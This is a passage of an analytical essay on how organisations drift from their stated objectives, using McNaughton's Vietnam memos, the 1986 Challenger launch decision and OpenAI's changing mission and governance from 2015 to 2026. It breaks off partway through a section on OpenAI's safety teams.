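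In a later memo to McNamara, he gave 70 per cent of the weight among US aims to avoiding "a humiliating US defeat (to our reputation as a guarantor)", 20 per cent to keeping South Vietnam and neighbouring territory out of Chinese hands, and 10 per cent to giving the South Vietnamese people "a better, freer way of life". He noted that helping a friend was not one of the aims.

Accounts differ on when McNaughton wrote these percentages. Time's *Pentagon Papers* places them a month after January 1965, while an extract from the Pentagon Papers on the website Famous Trials gives late March. The copy of *Proposed Course of Action re Vietnam* (1965) that Hostos Community College has put online is headed "3/24/65 (first draft)", though he may have used the same figures in an earlier paper. The date matters because the United States had deepened its commitment by then. Sustained bombing of the North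 began on 2 March and the first American ground troops landed on 8 March, according to an introduction to the State Department's *Aggression from the North* (1965).

In the memo, McNaughton compared the United States to a doctor whose patient may die. He wrote that however badly the region fared, America had to emerge as a "good doctor" that had kept its promises, taken risks, "gotten bloodied" and hurt the enemy badly. He suggested that if failure became certain, the United States could publicise everything that made South Vietnam a uniquely hopeless case, and perhaps use the next coup in Saigon as an occasion to leave.

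The percentages alone make him sound more indifferent to South Vietnam than he was. In the same memo he wrote that progress inside the country "is our main aim". Keeping territory out of Chinese hands also overlaps with keeping it non-Communist, so a generous reader could assign the stated objective 30 per cent instead of 10.

His memo of January 1966 is harder to read charitably. He wrote it during a pause in the bombing that lasted 37 days, according to the Defense Department's *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 a* (2011). "The present U.S. objective in Vietnam is to avoid humiliation," he wrote. He said that the original reasons for going in had become largely academic, and that the United States was staying to preserve its reputation as a guarantor and therefore its effectiveness in the rest of the world.

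The table applies the three codes for stated reasons to the dated documents, taking an independent, non-Communist South Vietnam as the objective.

| Document | Reasons given | Code |
|---|---|---|
| McNamara to Johnson, 16 March 1964 | Keep South Vietnam independent and non-Communist | Objective |
| | The world regards the war as a test case | Unlinked secondary aim |
| McNaughton's draft, 24 March 1965 | Avoid a humiliating defeat (70%) | Unlinked secondary aim |
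| | Keep territory from China (20%); a freer life for the South Vietnamese (10%) | Objective, on the generous reading |
| McNaughton's memo, January 1966 | Avoid humiliation, and so stay effective elsewhere | Unlinked secondary aim |

McNamara's test-case argument counts as unlinked because he explained how losing South Vietnam would hurt American credibility, but not how that credibility would help South Vietnam. So credibility was already an argument for the war in 1964, and by 1966 it appeared without the war aim.

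Three documents are too few to establish a trend, and their readers differed. McNamara wrote for the president, while McNaughton wrote for McNamara and could be blunt. Public statements hardly changed. The State Department's white paper of February 1965 described a South Vietnam "fighting for its life". In July, Ellsberg (1965), then working for McNaughton, drafted a statement for McNamara that still promised to do whatever was necessary to help the country preserve its independence.

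### Why leaving became harder

McNaughton warned in his March memo, before most of the troops arrived, that a large ground deployment had "no obvious circuit-breakers" and that once the troops were in, the United States could hardly withdraw them without admitting defeat. *National Security Action Memorandum Number 328* (Bundy, 1965) records that on 1 April Johnson approved up to 20,000 more support troops and two more Marine battalions, and allowed the Marines a more active role. That month John McCone, the director of the CIA, predicted in a memo quoted by Time that the war would demand "an ever-increasing commitment of U.S. personnel" without materially better chances of victory.

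By the end of June, Johnson was close to raising the American force from about 70,000 to more than 200,000. George Ball, the Under Secretary of State, told his colleagues that this was their last clear chance to decide otherwise. In a separate memo to Johnson, he wrote that heavy casualties would start "a well-nigh irreversible process", because the country would become too involved to stop short of its full objectives without national humiliation. He thought humiliation was more likely than achieving those objectives, even after terrible losses.

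He wanted to cap the American force at 72,000 troops, limit its combat role and negotiate a ceasefire with Hanoi, followed by a government that included the insurgents' political front. He expected an early withdrawal to damage America's standing in the world, but less than a defeat with several times as many troops would. He argued that nobody had ever blamed a great captain for a successful tactical withdrawal.

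An example with invented numbers shows why this was hard to accept. Suppose that leaving now would do 10 units of damage to America's reputation, that sending more troops and failing would do 20, and that success would do none. If only reputation counts, sending the troops is better whenever the chance of success is above 50 per cent. If they fail, leaving would then do 20 units of damage. If another failed attempt would do 30, escalating again is better whenever the chance of success is above 33 per cent. At the next decision, with 30 units of damage from leaving and 40 from failing, the threshold falls to 25 per cent. Escalation can therefore remain the better choice even as the chance of success falls each year.

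This result depends on each failure adding a similar amount of damage. If each failure doubled the damage, the required chance would stay at 50 per cent. The calculation also leaves out the people killed, and counting them would raise the required chance every time.

In mid-July 1965 McNaughton wrote that the situation had worsened for the second year in a row. He thought that even 200,000 to 400,000 American troops would give only a 50-50 chance of a "win" by 1968. He still recommended hitting the enemy's supply routes hard. In January 1966 he described how the government had gambled at each decision point and had raised the stake each time to avoid the damage of defaulting on its commitment.

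Psychologists have since found that people will put more into a failing course even when no nation's reputation is involved, a pattern they call *escalation of commitment*. In an experiment that Barry Staw published in 1976, business students playing executives divided a $20 million research budget between two parts of a company, one of which had already received extra money. When that part had done badly, students who had chosen it gave it about $13 million on average, while students who had inherited the choice gave it about $9 million. Staw attributed the difference to people's desire to justify their earlier decisions. Johnson's advisers were also judging the results of their own advice, though a classroom exercise cannot show what motivated them.

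In *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to President Johnson*, written early in 1966, Ball warned that the bombing would escalate however firmly officials meant to limit it, because a sustained programme "acquires a life and dynamism of its own". He said he was not accusing anybody of bad faith.

### Did credibility decide the choices?

The famous percentages come from a first draft by one official, McNaughton, and Johnson may never have seen them. McNaughton may not have been recommending them. *chapter vi numbed* (2011), a biographical blog post, finds hints of growing doubt in McNaughton's memos of 1964 and 1965. If he did have doubts, he might have written down the figures to show his superior how far the war had moved from its purpose.

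Other officials reasoned similarly. According to the extract on Famous Trials, "humiliation", or an equivalent phrase, appears in countless memos from the spring and summer of 1965, but nobody put the point as starkly as McNaughton. In a memo of 7 February 1965, excerpted in KC Johnson's *Vietnam & Cold War*, Bundy had recommended a policy of sustained reprisal against North Vietnam. He put the odds of success between 25 and 75 per cent, and argued that the policy would be worth it even if it failed, because it would at least answer the charge that America had not done all it could. McNaughton had travelled to Saigon with Bundy that month, so their papers are not fully independent evidence.

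McNamara's position is less clear. Time reports that in January 1965 he pencilled his approval on a statement by McNaughton that the real goal was to contain China, not to help a friend. That is consistent with McNaughton's low ranking of the South Vietnamese, but it puts containing China ahead of reputation. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, started from the security of South Vietnam. He wrote in *Paper Prepared by Secretary of State Rusk*, in early 1965, that it would be disastrous to let the Communist North overrun Southeast Asia.

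The best test is Johnson's decision in July 1965 to send far more troops. Officials who believed that South Vietnam was lost whatever they did could have had reason to fight on for reputation, but not for the stated objective. Ball came close to believing this and called the country "a lost cause", but McNamara did not believe it. In *Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965*, McNamara (1965) listed cutting losses and withdrawing as one of three options and admitted that the Viet Cong were winning. But in his memo of 20 July he forecast "a good chance of achieving an acceptable outcome" if Johnson sent the troops, and he listed an independent South Vietnam among the conditions for a favourable outcome. Anyone who accepted that forecast had reason to send the troops for the sake of both the stated objective and reputation.

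July 1965 is a clear divergence case for Ball and a doubtful one for McNamara. The timing of McNamara's optimism is still informative, because it arrived together with the recommendation it supported. According to the Pentagon Papers, he never again made such a hopeful statement about Vietnam while he was Secretary of Defense, except in public. The Defense Department's *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 5* (2011) describes the choice as a debate over strategy but "more basically, a debate over objectives".

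The evidence for drift is therefore strong for McNaughton, whose memos give the objective less weight over time, but weaker for the government as a whole. The papers are also a poor guide to Johnson's priorities, because their compilers worked mainly from Defense Department files and saw little from the White House.

### Is credibility worth fighting for?

Even if reputation was the deciding reason for the war, protecting it may have been a sound means to something important. Rusk argued this in a memo of 1 July 1965. He called the integrity of the American commitment "the principal pillar of peace throughout the world", and warned that if it became unreliable, the Communist powers would draw conclusions that would almost certainly lead to a catastrophic war. He still treated reputation as a means, but to world peace and no longer to saving South Vietnam. Somebody who takes peace as the real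 objective could say that American policy never drifted, because South Vietnam had always been a means. The text that Johnson approved in March 1964 gives this view some support, since it justified the objective partly by its effects outside South Vietnam.

The economist Thomas Schelling, a friend of McNaughton's, made the best-known version of the argument in *Arms and Influence* (1966). He defined the "face" that matters as other leaders' beliefs about how a country will act, and thought it one of the few things worth fighting over. He argued that few places are worth a major war in themselves, but that if an adversary predicts what America will do in Berlin from what it did in Asia, a retreat in Asia makes an attack on Berlin more likely. Walt Rostow, the State Department's chief planner, had made the same comparison in February 1964, when he called the commitments to South Vietnam "no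 less explicit" than those to Berlin.

Later research has tested whether adversaries reason this way. In *Peripheral Visions* (1994), Ted Hopf studied what Soviet leaders and experts said after American defeats and victories in the Third World. He found that they seldom concluded from a defeat that the United States would abandon Europe or Japan. Jonathan Mercer studied crises before the First World War in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) and argued that governments rarely conclude that an adversary lacks resolve because it backed down. They tend to attribute the retreat to circumstances. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press examined how leaders judged threats in the 1930s and during the Cold War crises over Berlin and Cuba. He found that they looked mainly at the other side's current power and interests, and paid little attention to whether it had kept its word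 before.

The question is still open. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo reported in 2015, from statistics on a much larger number of disputes, that countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges. Case studies may miss such an effect because leaders do not always write down an assumption that everyone shares. But to justify the war of 1965, the effect would have to be large and, as Ball argued, larger than the damage from losing later. Officials in 1965 had asserted the link much more often than they had checked it. McNaughton saw part of the difficulty in January 1966, when he warned that America should not consider its obligation greater than other countries did, since its reputation depended on their opinions.

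In *Choosing War* (1999), Fredrik Logevall, a historian of the war, found that many allied governments doubted that American credibility required a war in Vietnam, and some thought fighting would harm it. In his account, Johnson and his advisers were also protecting the Democratic Party's credibility at home and their own standing, having promised for years that the policy would work. This would explain why the allies' doubts had so little effect in Washington.

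There is little direct evidence of such motives. In March 1964 Michael Forrestal, a member of the White House staff, recorded that a Time correspondent had accused Johnson of refusing to attack the North for fear of a political crisis before the election. Forrestal told him this was "hogwash". The alleged motive favoured restraint, and it would have mattered less after Johnson's landslide in November. But an official can defend the nation's reputation much more easily than his own in a memo to the president, so the files probably understate the personal motive. McNamara's report gave several paragraphs to foreign policy and a single sentence to the domestic stakes.

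## The Challenger launch, 1986: schedule pressure and a rival explanation

Nobody at NASA is known to have written down their priorities, as McNaughton did on Vietnam, before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Investigators had to infer what the managers cared about from engineering reports, flight reviews and testimony about a telephone conference the night before the launch. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission, published much of this evidence. Many people concluded that NASA's schedule had displaced safety. Diane Vaughan, the sociologist who described the normalisation of deviance, studied the Commission's archive and concluded that the managers believed they were following safety procedure.

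### Damage that became acceptable

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built their motors, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work. Each motor was made of steel segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint. At ignition, the first ring had to close a gap within a fraction of a second, and the second was a backup. The Rogers Commission found that the seals in one joint of Challenger's right booster failed and let hot gas through.

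The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. According to the Rogers Commission, NASA and Thiokol responded to damage by raising the amount they would accept.

| Flight | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a first ring by 0.053 inches | Kept flying, and left the damage out of the top-level review for the next flight |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches, cited a test in which a ring sealed with 0.095 inches missing, and kept flying |
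| January 1985 | Hot gas had passed a first ring and heated the backup | Called the condition "not desirable but acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A first ring in the nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed; the backup had eroded too | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for each later flight |

A launch constraint was a formal bar on flying until engineers resolved a problem or had good reason to think it would not recur.

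NASA also required systems like this one to survive a single failure. Tests had shown that the joints opened slightly under pressure, which could leave the backup ring unable to seal. In March 1983, days before the sixth flight, headquarters waived the requirement for these joints. Two NASA officials later indicated that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but the official who signed it denied this.

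### The night of 27 January

Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. Thiokol's engineers had tested how well a squeezed ring followed the metal as a joint opened. The ring kept contact at 100°F, lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and at 50°F had not regained it after ten minutes. The coldest previous launch, in January 1985, when the rings were at 53°F (12°C), had produced the worst leak of soot past a first ring.

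The main conference began at about 8.45 p.m. and linked 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol seal specialist, explained that cold rubber would seal more slowly. He later compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. Others asked him to quantify the danger, and he could not. Someone pointed out that soot had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had leaked much more. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F.

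Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, answered that the data did not change NASA's existing reasons for accepting the risk. His colleague George Hardy said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy also asked, in words to that effect, whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. He later explained that NASA had no launch limit for joint temperature and Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights.

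Thiokol's team left the call for a planned five minutes and stayed off for about thirty. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, testified to the Rogers Commission that NASA had directed the company to reassess its data. Mulloy denied this and said that Thiokol had asked for the break. During the break, Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior Thiokol manager present, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision. Boisjoly recalled that no engineer had spoken in favour of launching.

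Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launch, saying the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The senior officials who controlled the launch never heard about the dispute, and according to the Rogers Commission, nobody had thought to invite NASA's safety staff. Challenger lifted off at 11:38 the next morning with its joints at an estimated 31°F.

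The managers had compared only the flights with damage, which showed no clear pattern between 53°F and 75°F. When the undamaged flights are included, the data show that joints between segments were damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above.

A change in testing was another possible cause of the damage. From February 1984 technicians tested these joints with air at a higher pressure, which could blow holes in the protective putty, and all four cold flights came after that change. But damage was still linked to cold among the 15 flights from then on: six had damage, including the four coldest. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the six damaged ones would be about 1 per cent (15 of the 1,365 ways to pick four flights from 15). This calculation does not establish what would happen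 at 31°F, but it uses only flight records that NASA and Thiokol already had.

### The case that schedule displaced safety

NASA had won approval for the shuttle by promising Congress "routine and economical" space flight, with fees for launching commercial satellites covering much of the cost, so more flights meant more income. The agency flew five missions in 1984 and nine in 1985, and Challenger carried a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe, partly to promote the programme. On this reading, NASA at first pursued its schedule and its image as a routine carrier to keep the programme going, but came to base decisions on them that it was supposed to base on its safety rules.

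The Commission's findings give this reading considerable support. It concluded that NASA seemed to have waived launch constraints at the expense of safety, and that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". Boisjoly had warned his company in July 1985 that it might lose the motor contract if it did not fix the seals, so its managers had a commercial reason to keep Marshall happy. Mason, however, testified that Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him.

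Documents from before the accident also show concern for the schedule. In August 1985 Marshall and Thiokol managers told headquarters that the lack of a good backup seal was "most critical". In the same briefing they recommended qualifying a second supplier of putty to protect the flight schedule. That December a Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, proposed marking the seal problem as closed in NASA's tracking system, although nobody had fixed the problem. When the Commission asked why, he said Marshall had requested it.

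Calling this drift is complicated because frequent flight was one of NASA's public promises. A manager who cared about the schedule was not necessarily serving a secondary aim. But the promise did not justify using the schedule to decide whether a seal was safe.

### Vaughan's explanation

Vaughan also expected at first to find misconduct, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She then reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 on, using interviews and a collection of more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents. She published the result in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and summarised it in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998). She concluded that the launch was a mistake but that the managers had broken no rules.

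In her account, the normalisation of deviance was a repeated cycle. Each time the boosters came back with unexpected damage, engineers and managers first treated it as an increased risk. They then ran tests, found a local cause, made a correction and officially classed the risk as acceptable. They judged the next case of damage against that decision instead of the original design, which allowed no damage. NASA moved far from its original standard without taking any single step that looked reckless.

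Several things made the damage look less alarming than it does now. The shuttle was a new, reusable vehicle, so engineers expected to find something to repair after every flight. Many flights had no seal damage, and the cases of damage seemed to have separate causes. Vaughan argues that the group would have had a much clearer warning if the damage had appeared on every flight or all at once.

Vaughan attributes the group's persistence to what she calls the culture of production. NASA's engineers were expected to do rigorous quantitative analysis, attend to cost and schedule, and follow a growing body of procedure. Schedule pressure discouraged them from stopping flights for long tests, and completing every required review then reassured them that their conclusions were sound. She thinks the pressure affected what people saw as reasonable, usually without their weighing lives against deadlines.

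People outside the booster group could have objected, but they depended on the group for their information. The shuttle had some 60 million parts, and senior reviewers could mostly challenge only what the specialists chose to present. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that an organisation's size and division of labour can keep a problem from being noticed even when nobody is trying to hide it.

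On this account, the same habits shaped the conference on 27 January. Marshall's managers demanded the hard numbers they expected in any review and did not accept an engineer's well-founded worry instead. Vaughan reports that all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the conference expecting further damage but not a catastrophe.

In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a hostile review of Vaughan's book, Allinson objects that her account reduces the launch to administrators following routine. The worry is fair if one takes explaining a decision to mean excusing it. Vaughan does write that people must answer for the harm they cause, but she argues that punishing them leaves the next manager facing the same pressures.

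### Which records separate the two readings?

The best-known remarks fit both explanations. Mulloy's comment about April could come from a manager who cared only about the schedule, or from one who thought Thiokol was inventing a rule without adequate evidence. The request that Lund put on his management hat could mean that he should decide on financial grounds, or that somebody had to settle a technical disagreement. The 1983 waiver could have been a concession to the schedule or an honest judgement that the backup would usually work.

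NASA's decision earlier on 27 January to call off that day's launch is more informative. It did so because of crosswinds, for which it had a written limit, according to testimony to the Rogers Commission. Managers accepted a delay to avoid a hazard they recognised, yet by the next morning they were ready to launch despite another that they had learned to accept. This favours Vaughan's explanation, but only moderately, because the crosswinds delayed the launch by just a day, whereas a 53°F limit might have grounded the shuttle for much of the winter.

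Hardy's promise not to overrule Thiokol also counts against the idea that Marshall meant to launch regardless of the engineers' advice. Boisjoly, who had opposed the launch, remembered the promise too, which makes it less likely that Hardy improved his story afterwards. Boisjoly's charts for that evening included the reasons for continuing to fly under normal conditions, so managers worried about the timetable were not the only ones who accepted seal damage.

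Other records cast doubt on Vaughan's claim that no rules were broken. NASA's procedures required Marshall to report launch constraints to the programme office at Johnson Space Center, and the Commission found that the office apparently did not know about this one. Even if Marshall failed to report it, that does not show that Marshall was hiding the problem, since its managers had described the seal damage in detail to headquarters in August.

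Lund's testimony is harder to reconcile with ordinary procedure. He said that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that on this night, for the first time in his experience with Marshall, it was trying to prove that it was not. The next morning Rockwell, which built the orbiter, said it could not assure NASA that it was safe to launch with ice on the pad. The Commission thought NASA again appeared to want proof of danger. A group that simply wanted strong evidence should also have wanted it for launching. Vaughan can reply that everyone started from the risk they had already accepted, but she also says that schedule concerns made the challenges unusually harsh.

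On balance, the evidence suggests that Marshall's managers still wanted a safe flight but had changed their standard of acceptable risk. The case against Thiokol's managers is stronger, because they reversed their own engineers' advice after an important customer objected to it.

A changed standard can still be part of drift if schedule pressure caused the change, because safety decisions then depended on the schedule, even though nobody noticed. Had new evidence caused it, people without a deadline would have accepted the same damage. The erosion of April 1985 far exceeded the maximum that engineers had calculated for a ring that sealed, and NASA kept flying with a stricter leak test. It is therefore hard to believe that NASA was setting the limit on evidence alone.

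### Columbia and the February 2004 date

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing during launch. NASA's original requirements did not allow debris to strike the shuttle, but foam had been coming off since the early flights, and engineers gradually came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. With Vaughan's help, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared this pattern with Challenger in its August 2003 report.

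The Board also examined schedule pressure. After large cost overruns on the International Space Station, NASA had promised to launch Node 2, a connecting module that would complete the station's American core, by 19 February 2004. Managers received a screensaver that counted down the seconds to that date. In October 2002 a large piece of foam struck a booster on another shuttle. Managers did not give the strike the formal classification that would have required a prompt resolution, and they let the next flights proceed.

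While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried to get pictures of its wing, but managers did not pursue them. The Board found that the engineers had to show the situation was unsafe, whereas NASA would normally require proof that it was safe. It judged that the firm date had influenced many decisions before the flight and may have subtly affected how managers handled both foam strikes. It did not conclude that managers had knowingly chosen the date over the crew's safety. It recommended a flight schedule that matched NASA's resources, with regular checks on whether deadlines were adding risk.

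The February date could not have created NASA's loose standard on foam damage, because NASA had accepted such damage for some twenty years before it set the date. The date could still have helped keep that standard in place.

An unsafe decision made under pressure therefore does not by itself show that an organisation's aim has changed, because managers who sincerely misjudge a risk may make the same decision. The same is true when a company releases an AI model despite its testers' doubts. A memo in which managers called the risk unacceptable but chose to proceed to meet a deadline would be much stronger evidence.

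## OpenAI's mission and structure, 2015 to 2026

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that promised to do research without needing to make money. Ten years later it was a nonprofit foundation that controlled a company worth about $500 billion. Elon Musk, who co-founded it and gave it $38 million, says the other founders abandoned its mission for profit. OpenAI says its mission is the same and costs far more than donors would pay. Enough dated documents survive to check when OpenAI changed its stated objective, and whether it did so before or after changing its conduct.

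### The founding promises

In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that nobody could realistically stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a nonprofit, so that the technology would belong to the world. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from a coalition of critics that includes former OpenAI employees, quotes this message under a heading that calls OpenAI an attempt to solve the problem of profit-driven development. Altman was also proposing to beat a rival, so competition was part of the idea from the start.

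The public announcement that December did not mention Google. In it, OpenAI said its goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It also promised that its researchers would publish their work and that it would share any patents with the world.

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter with a fuller statement of its mission, which was now to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI expected to need substantial resources, and said that to fulfill its mission it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

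The Charter also warns that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises "to stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to trigger its promise to stop, so the promise is easy to avoid. Still, it is a written stopping condition, which most companies never produce. The 2025 clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also depends on what rivals do, but it can loosen OpenAI's rules after a rival's release, whereas the promise would make OpenAI stop in response to a rival's progress.

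### Why the founders wanted a company

In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could sell equity, saying it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing power and in attracting talented people. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, the partnership agreement put the charitable purpose ahead of profit, and OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

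Musk sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024, and the dispute made many of the founders' private messages public. Several support OpenAI's account. The founders discussed a for-profit company in 2017, while Musk was still involved, and the talks failed partly because he wanted control of it. In December 2018, after leaving the board, he wrote that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it", which is hard to reconcile with any claim that the mission never required such sums.

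Other documents support Musk's case. In notes from 2017, Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, worried about assuring Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit. "If three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie", he wrote, referring to a kind of for-profit company. He also asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers had quoted the notes out of context. Brockman wrote them privately, before anyone had sued, so they are better evidence of his worries than anything he could say in court. But they are only one founder's notes, and Musk's side chose the extracts.

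The messages also show that, within weeks of the founding, openness was partly a way to attract researchers. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told the others that the laboratory should share less of its science as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was right for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". The later disappearance of that openness is therefore poor evidence that anyone's priorities had changed.

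No court has ruled on whether OpenAI betrayed its mission. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury in Oakland, California, took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports. Fortune (2026) gives the time limit as three years. The jury was advisory, but OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day.

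Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal, according to PBS. Because other claims remain open, he needs a separate final judgment on the decided claims before he can appeal, and he requested one on 19 May. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal commentary written after 10 August 2026, says the judge had not yet granted the request and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. The two sides were in court-ordered mediation while Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims went ahead.

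Both sides stood to gain from their version of the history. Musk owns a rival AI company, and the jury did not rule on OpenAI's argument that he had tried to hire away its staff to build one. The verdict could clear the way for OpenAI to sell shares to the public, according to Fortune.

### The mission in the tax forms

American nonprofits describe their mission on a tax form every year, and the IRS can use the description to judge whether they still qualify for tax exemption. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) extracted OpenAI's description for each tax year from 2016 to 2024.

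| Tax year | OpenAI's mission text |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit "humanity as a whole", "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; help the world build safe AI; "openly share our plans and capabilities" |
| 2018 | Drops the promise to share plans openly |
| 2020 | Drops "as a whole" |
| 2021 | Replaces helping the world build safe AI with a goal to "develop and responsibly deploy" it |
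| 2022 | Adds "safely", giving AI that "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2023 | No change |
| 2024 | Keeps one sentence: to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |

OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, dated 13 November 2024, was the last to include "safely" and the phrase about financial return in its mission statement. The mission statement on the 2024 form omits both. OpenAI dated that form 17 November 2025, three weeks after it completed its restructuring.

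Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed that OpenAI had removed "safely" from the mission line in its 2024 tax form, and linked the change to the company's growing focus on profit. The deletion matters less than the headlines suggested. "Safely" had been in only two earlier forms, not all of them as Fortune (2026) reported, although the forms had mentioned building "safe" AI since 2016. The 2024 form still says "safely benefits humanity" in its account of the year's work. The new mission line also repeats the 2018 Charter, but leaves out the Charter's next sentence, about trying to build "safe and beneficial AGI".

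The phrase on financial return is more revealing because OpenAI repeated it for five tax years, 2019 to 2023, while its subsidiary was taking money from investors who expected a return. Strictly, the form describes only the nonprofit, which had no shareholders, but anyone who relied on it would have misunderstood how the organisation as a whole was funded. This is closer to decoupling, the gap between policy and practice that Meyer and Rowan described, than to a change of aim in 2024.

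In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its founders had adopted "the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity". The founding announcement expressed a similar objective in different words. The letter omits the announcement's promise about financial return, which was the part in dispute.

### Who can put pressure on the board

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of publicly traded companies to put profit ahead of ethical concerns. Suppose a company keeps its factories clean at some cost to profit. A bidder who plans to pollute and earn more offers shareholders a high price. Each small shareholder may dislike pollution, but her few shares will not decide the outcome, so she does not feel responsible for it and sells. Directors who want to keep their jobs foresee this and start polluting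 before any bidder appears.

OpenAI had no such shareholders, and its nonprofit board had no duty to make a profit. The Harvard Law Review chapter argues that the pressure came instead from "superstakeholders", employees and investors who held a share of future profits and also supplied something essential to the company. OpenAI could not afford to pay scarce researchers entirely in cash, so it gave them equity. In February 2024 employees sold shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Microsoft both invested in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, and Altman once said that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers.

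This is a version of resource dependence, the theory that Tremblay Boire applied to nonprofits. The chapter adds that equity changes what suppliers and staff want. Someone paid only a salary prefers a stable employer, but an employee with shares gains far more from a risky success than she loses from a failure. The chapter describes two problems with tying pay to safety goals. Safety is hard to measure, and shares that vest after three years do little to restrain someone whose work might cause harm in twenty years.

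The nonprofit that controlled OpenAI had only one employee and $7.8 million in expenses, mostly grants, according to its tax form for 2024. But its directors could also draw on the company's staff.

### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

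The employees claimed in their letter that the directors had told managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". If the directors did say this, they had a reasonable basis in the Charter, which puts the duty to humanity first. They saw the company only as a means of fulfilling that duty.

The crisis fits the chapter's theory well in that the board had full legal power to dismiss Altman, but employees and Microsoft reversed the decision without casting a vote. The employees also had money at stake. Outside investors were pulling back from a planned purchase of employee shares, and some were considering valuing OpenAI's equity at zero.

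But the same events would have followed if the employees had simply trusted Altman more than a board that would not explain itself. Knowing whether staff with little or no equity signed less often would help separate the two motives, but nobody has published that comparison. The chapter describes its own account as speculation.

It is also unclear whether safety and market position called for different decisions. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board and reported in March 2024 that it came from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Two of the departed directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, disagreed in part, writing in The Economist that May that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Both sides had motives for their accounts, since OpenAI needed to reassure investors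 and the former directors needed to justify a decision that had failed. The crisis therefore shows who held power at OpenAI more clearly than it shows what they used it for.

### Departures and closed teams

If OpenAI wanted capital to develop safe AGI, some of it should have gone to safety research. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems more capable than people. It promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years.

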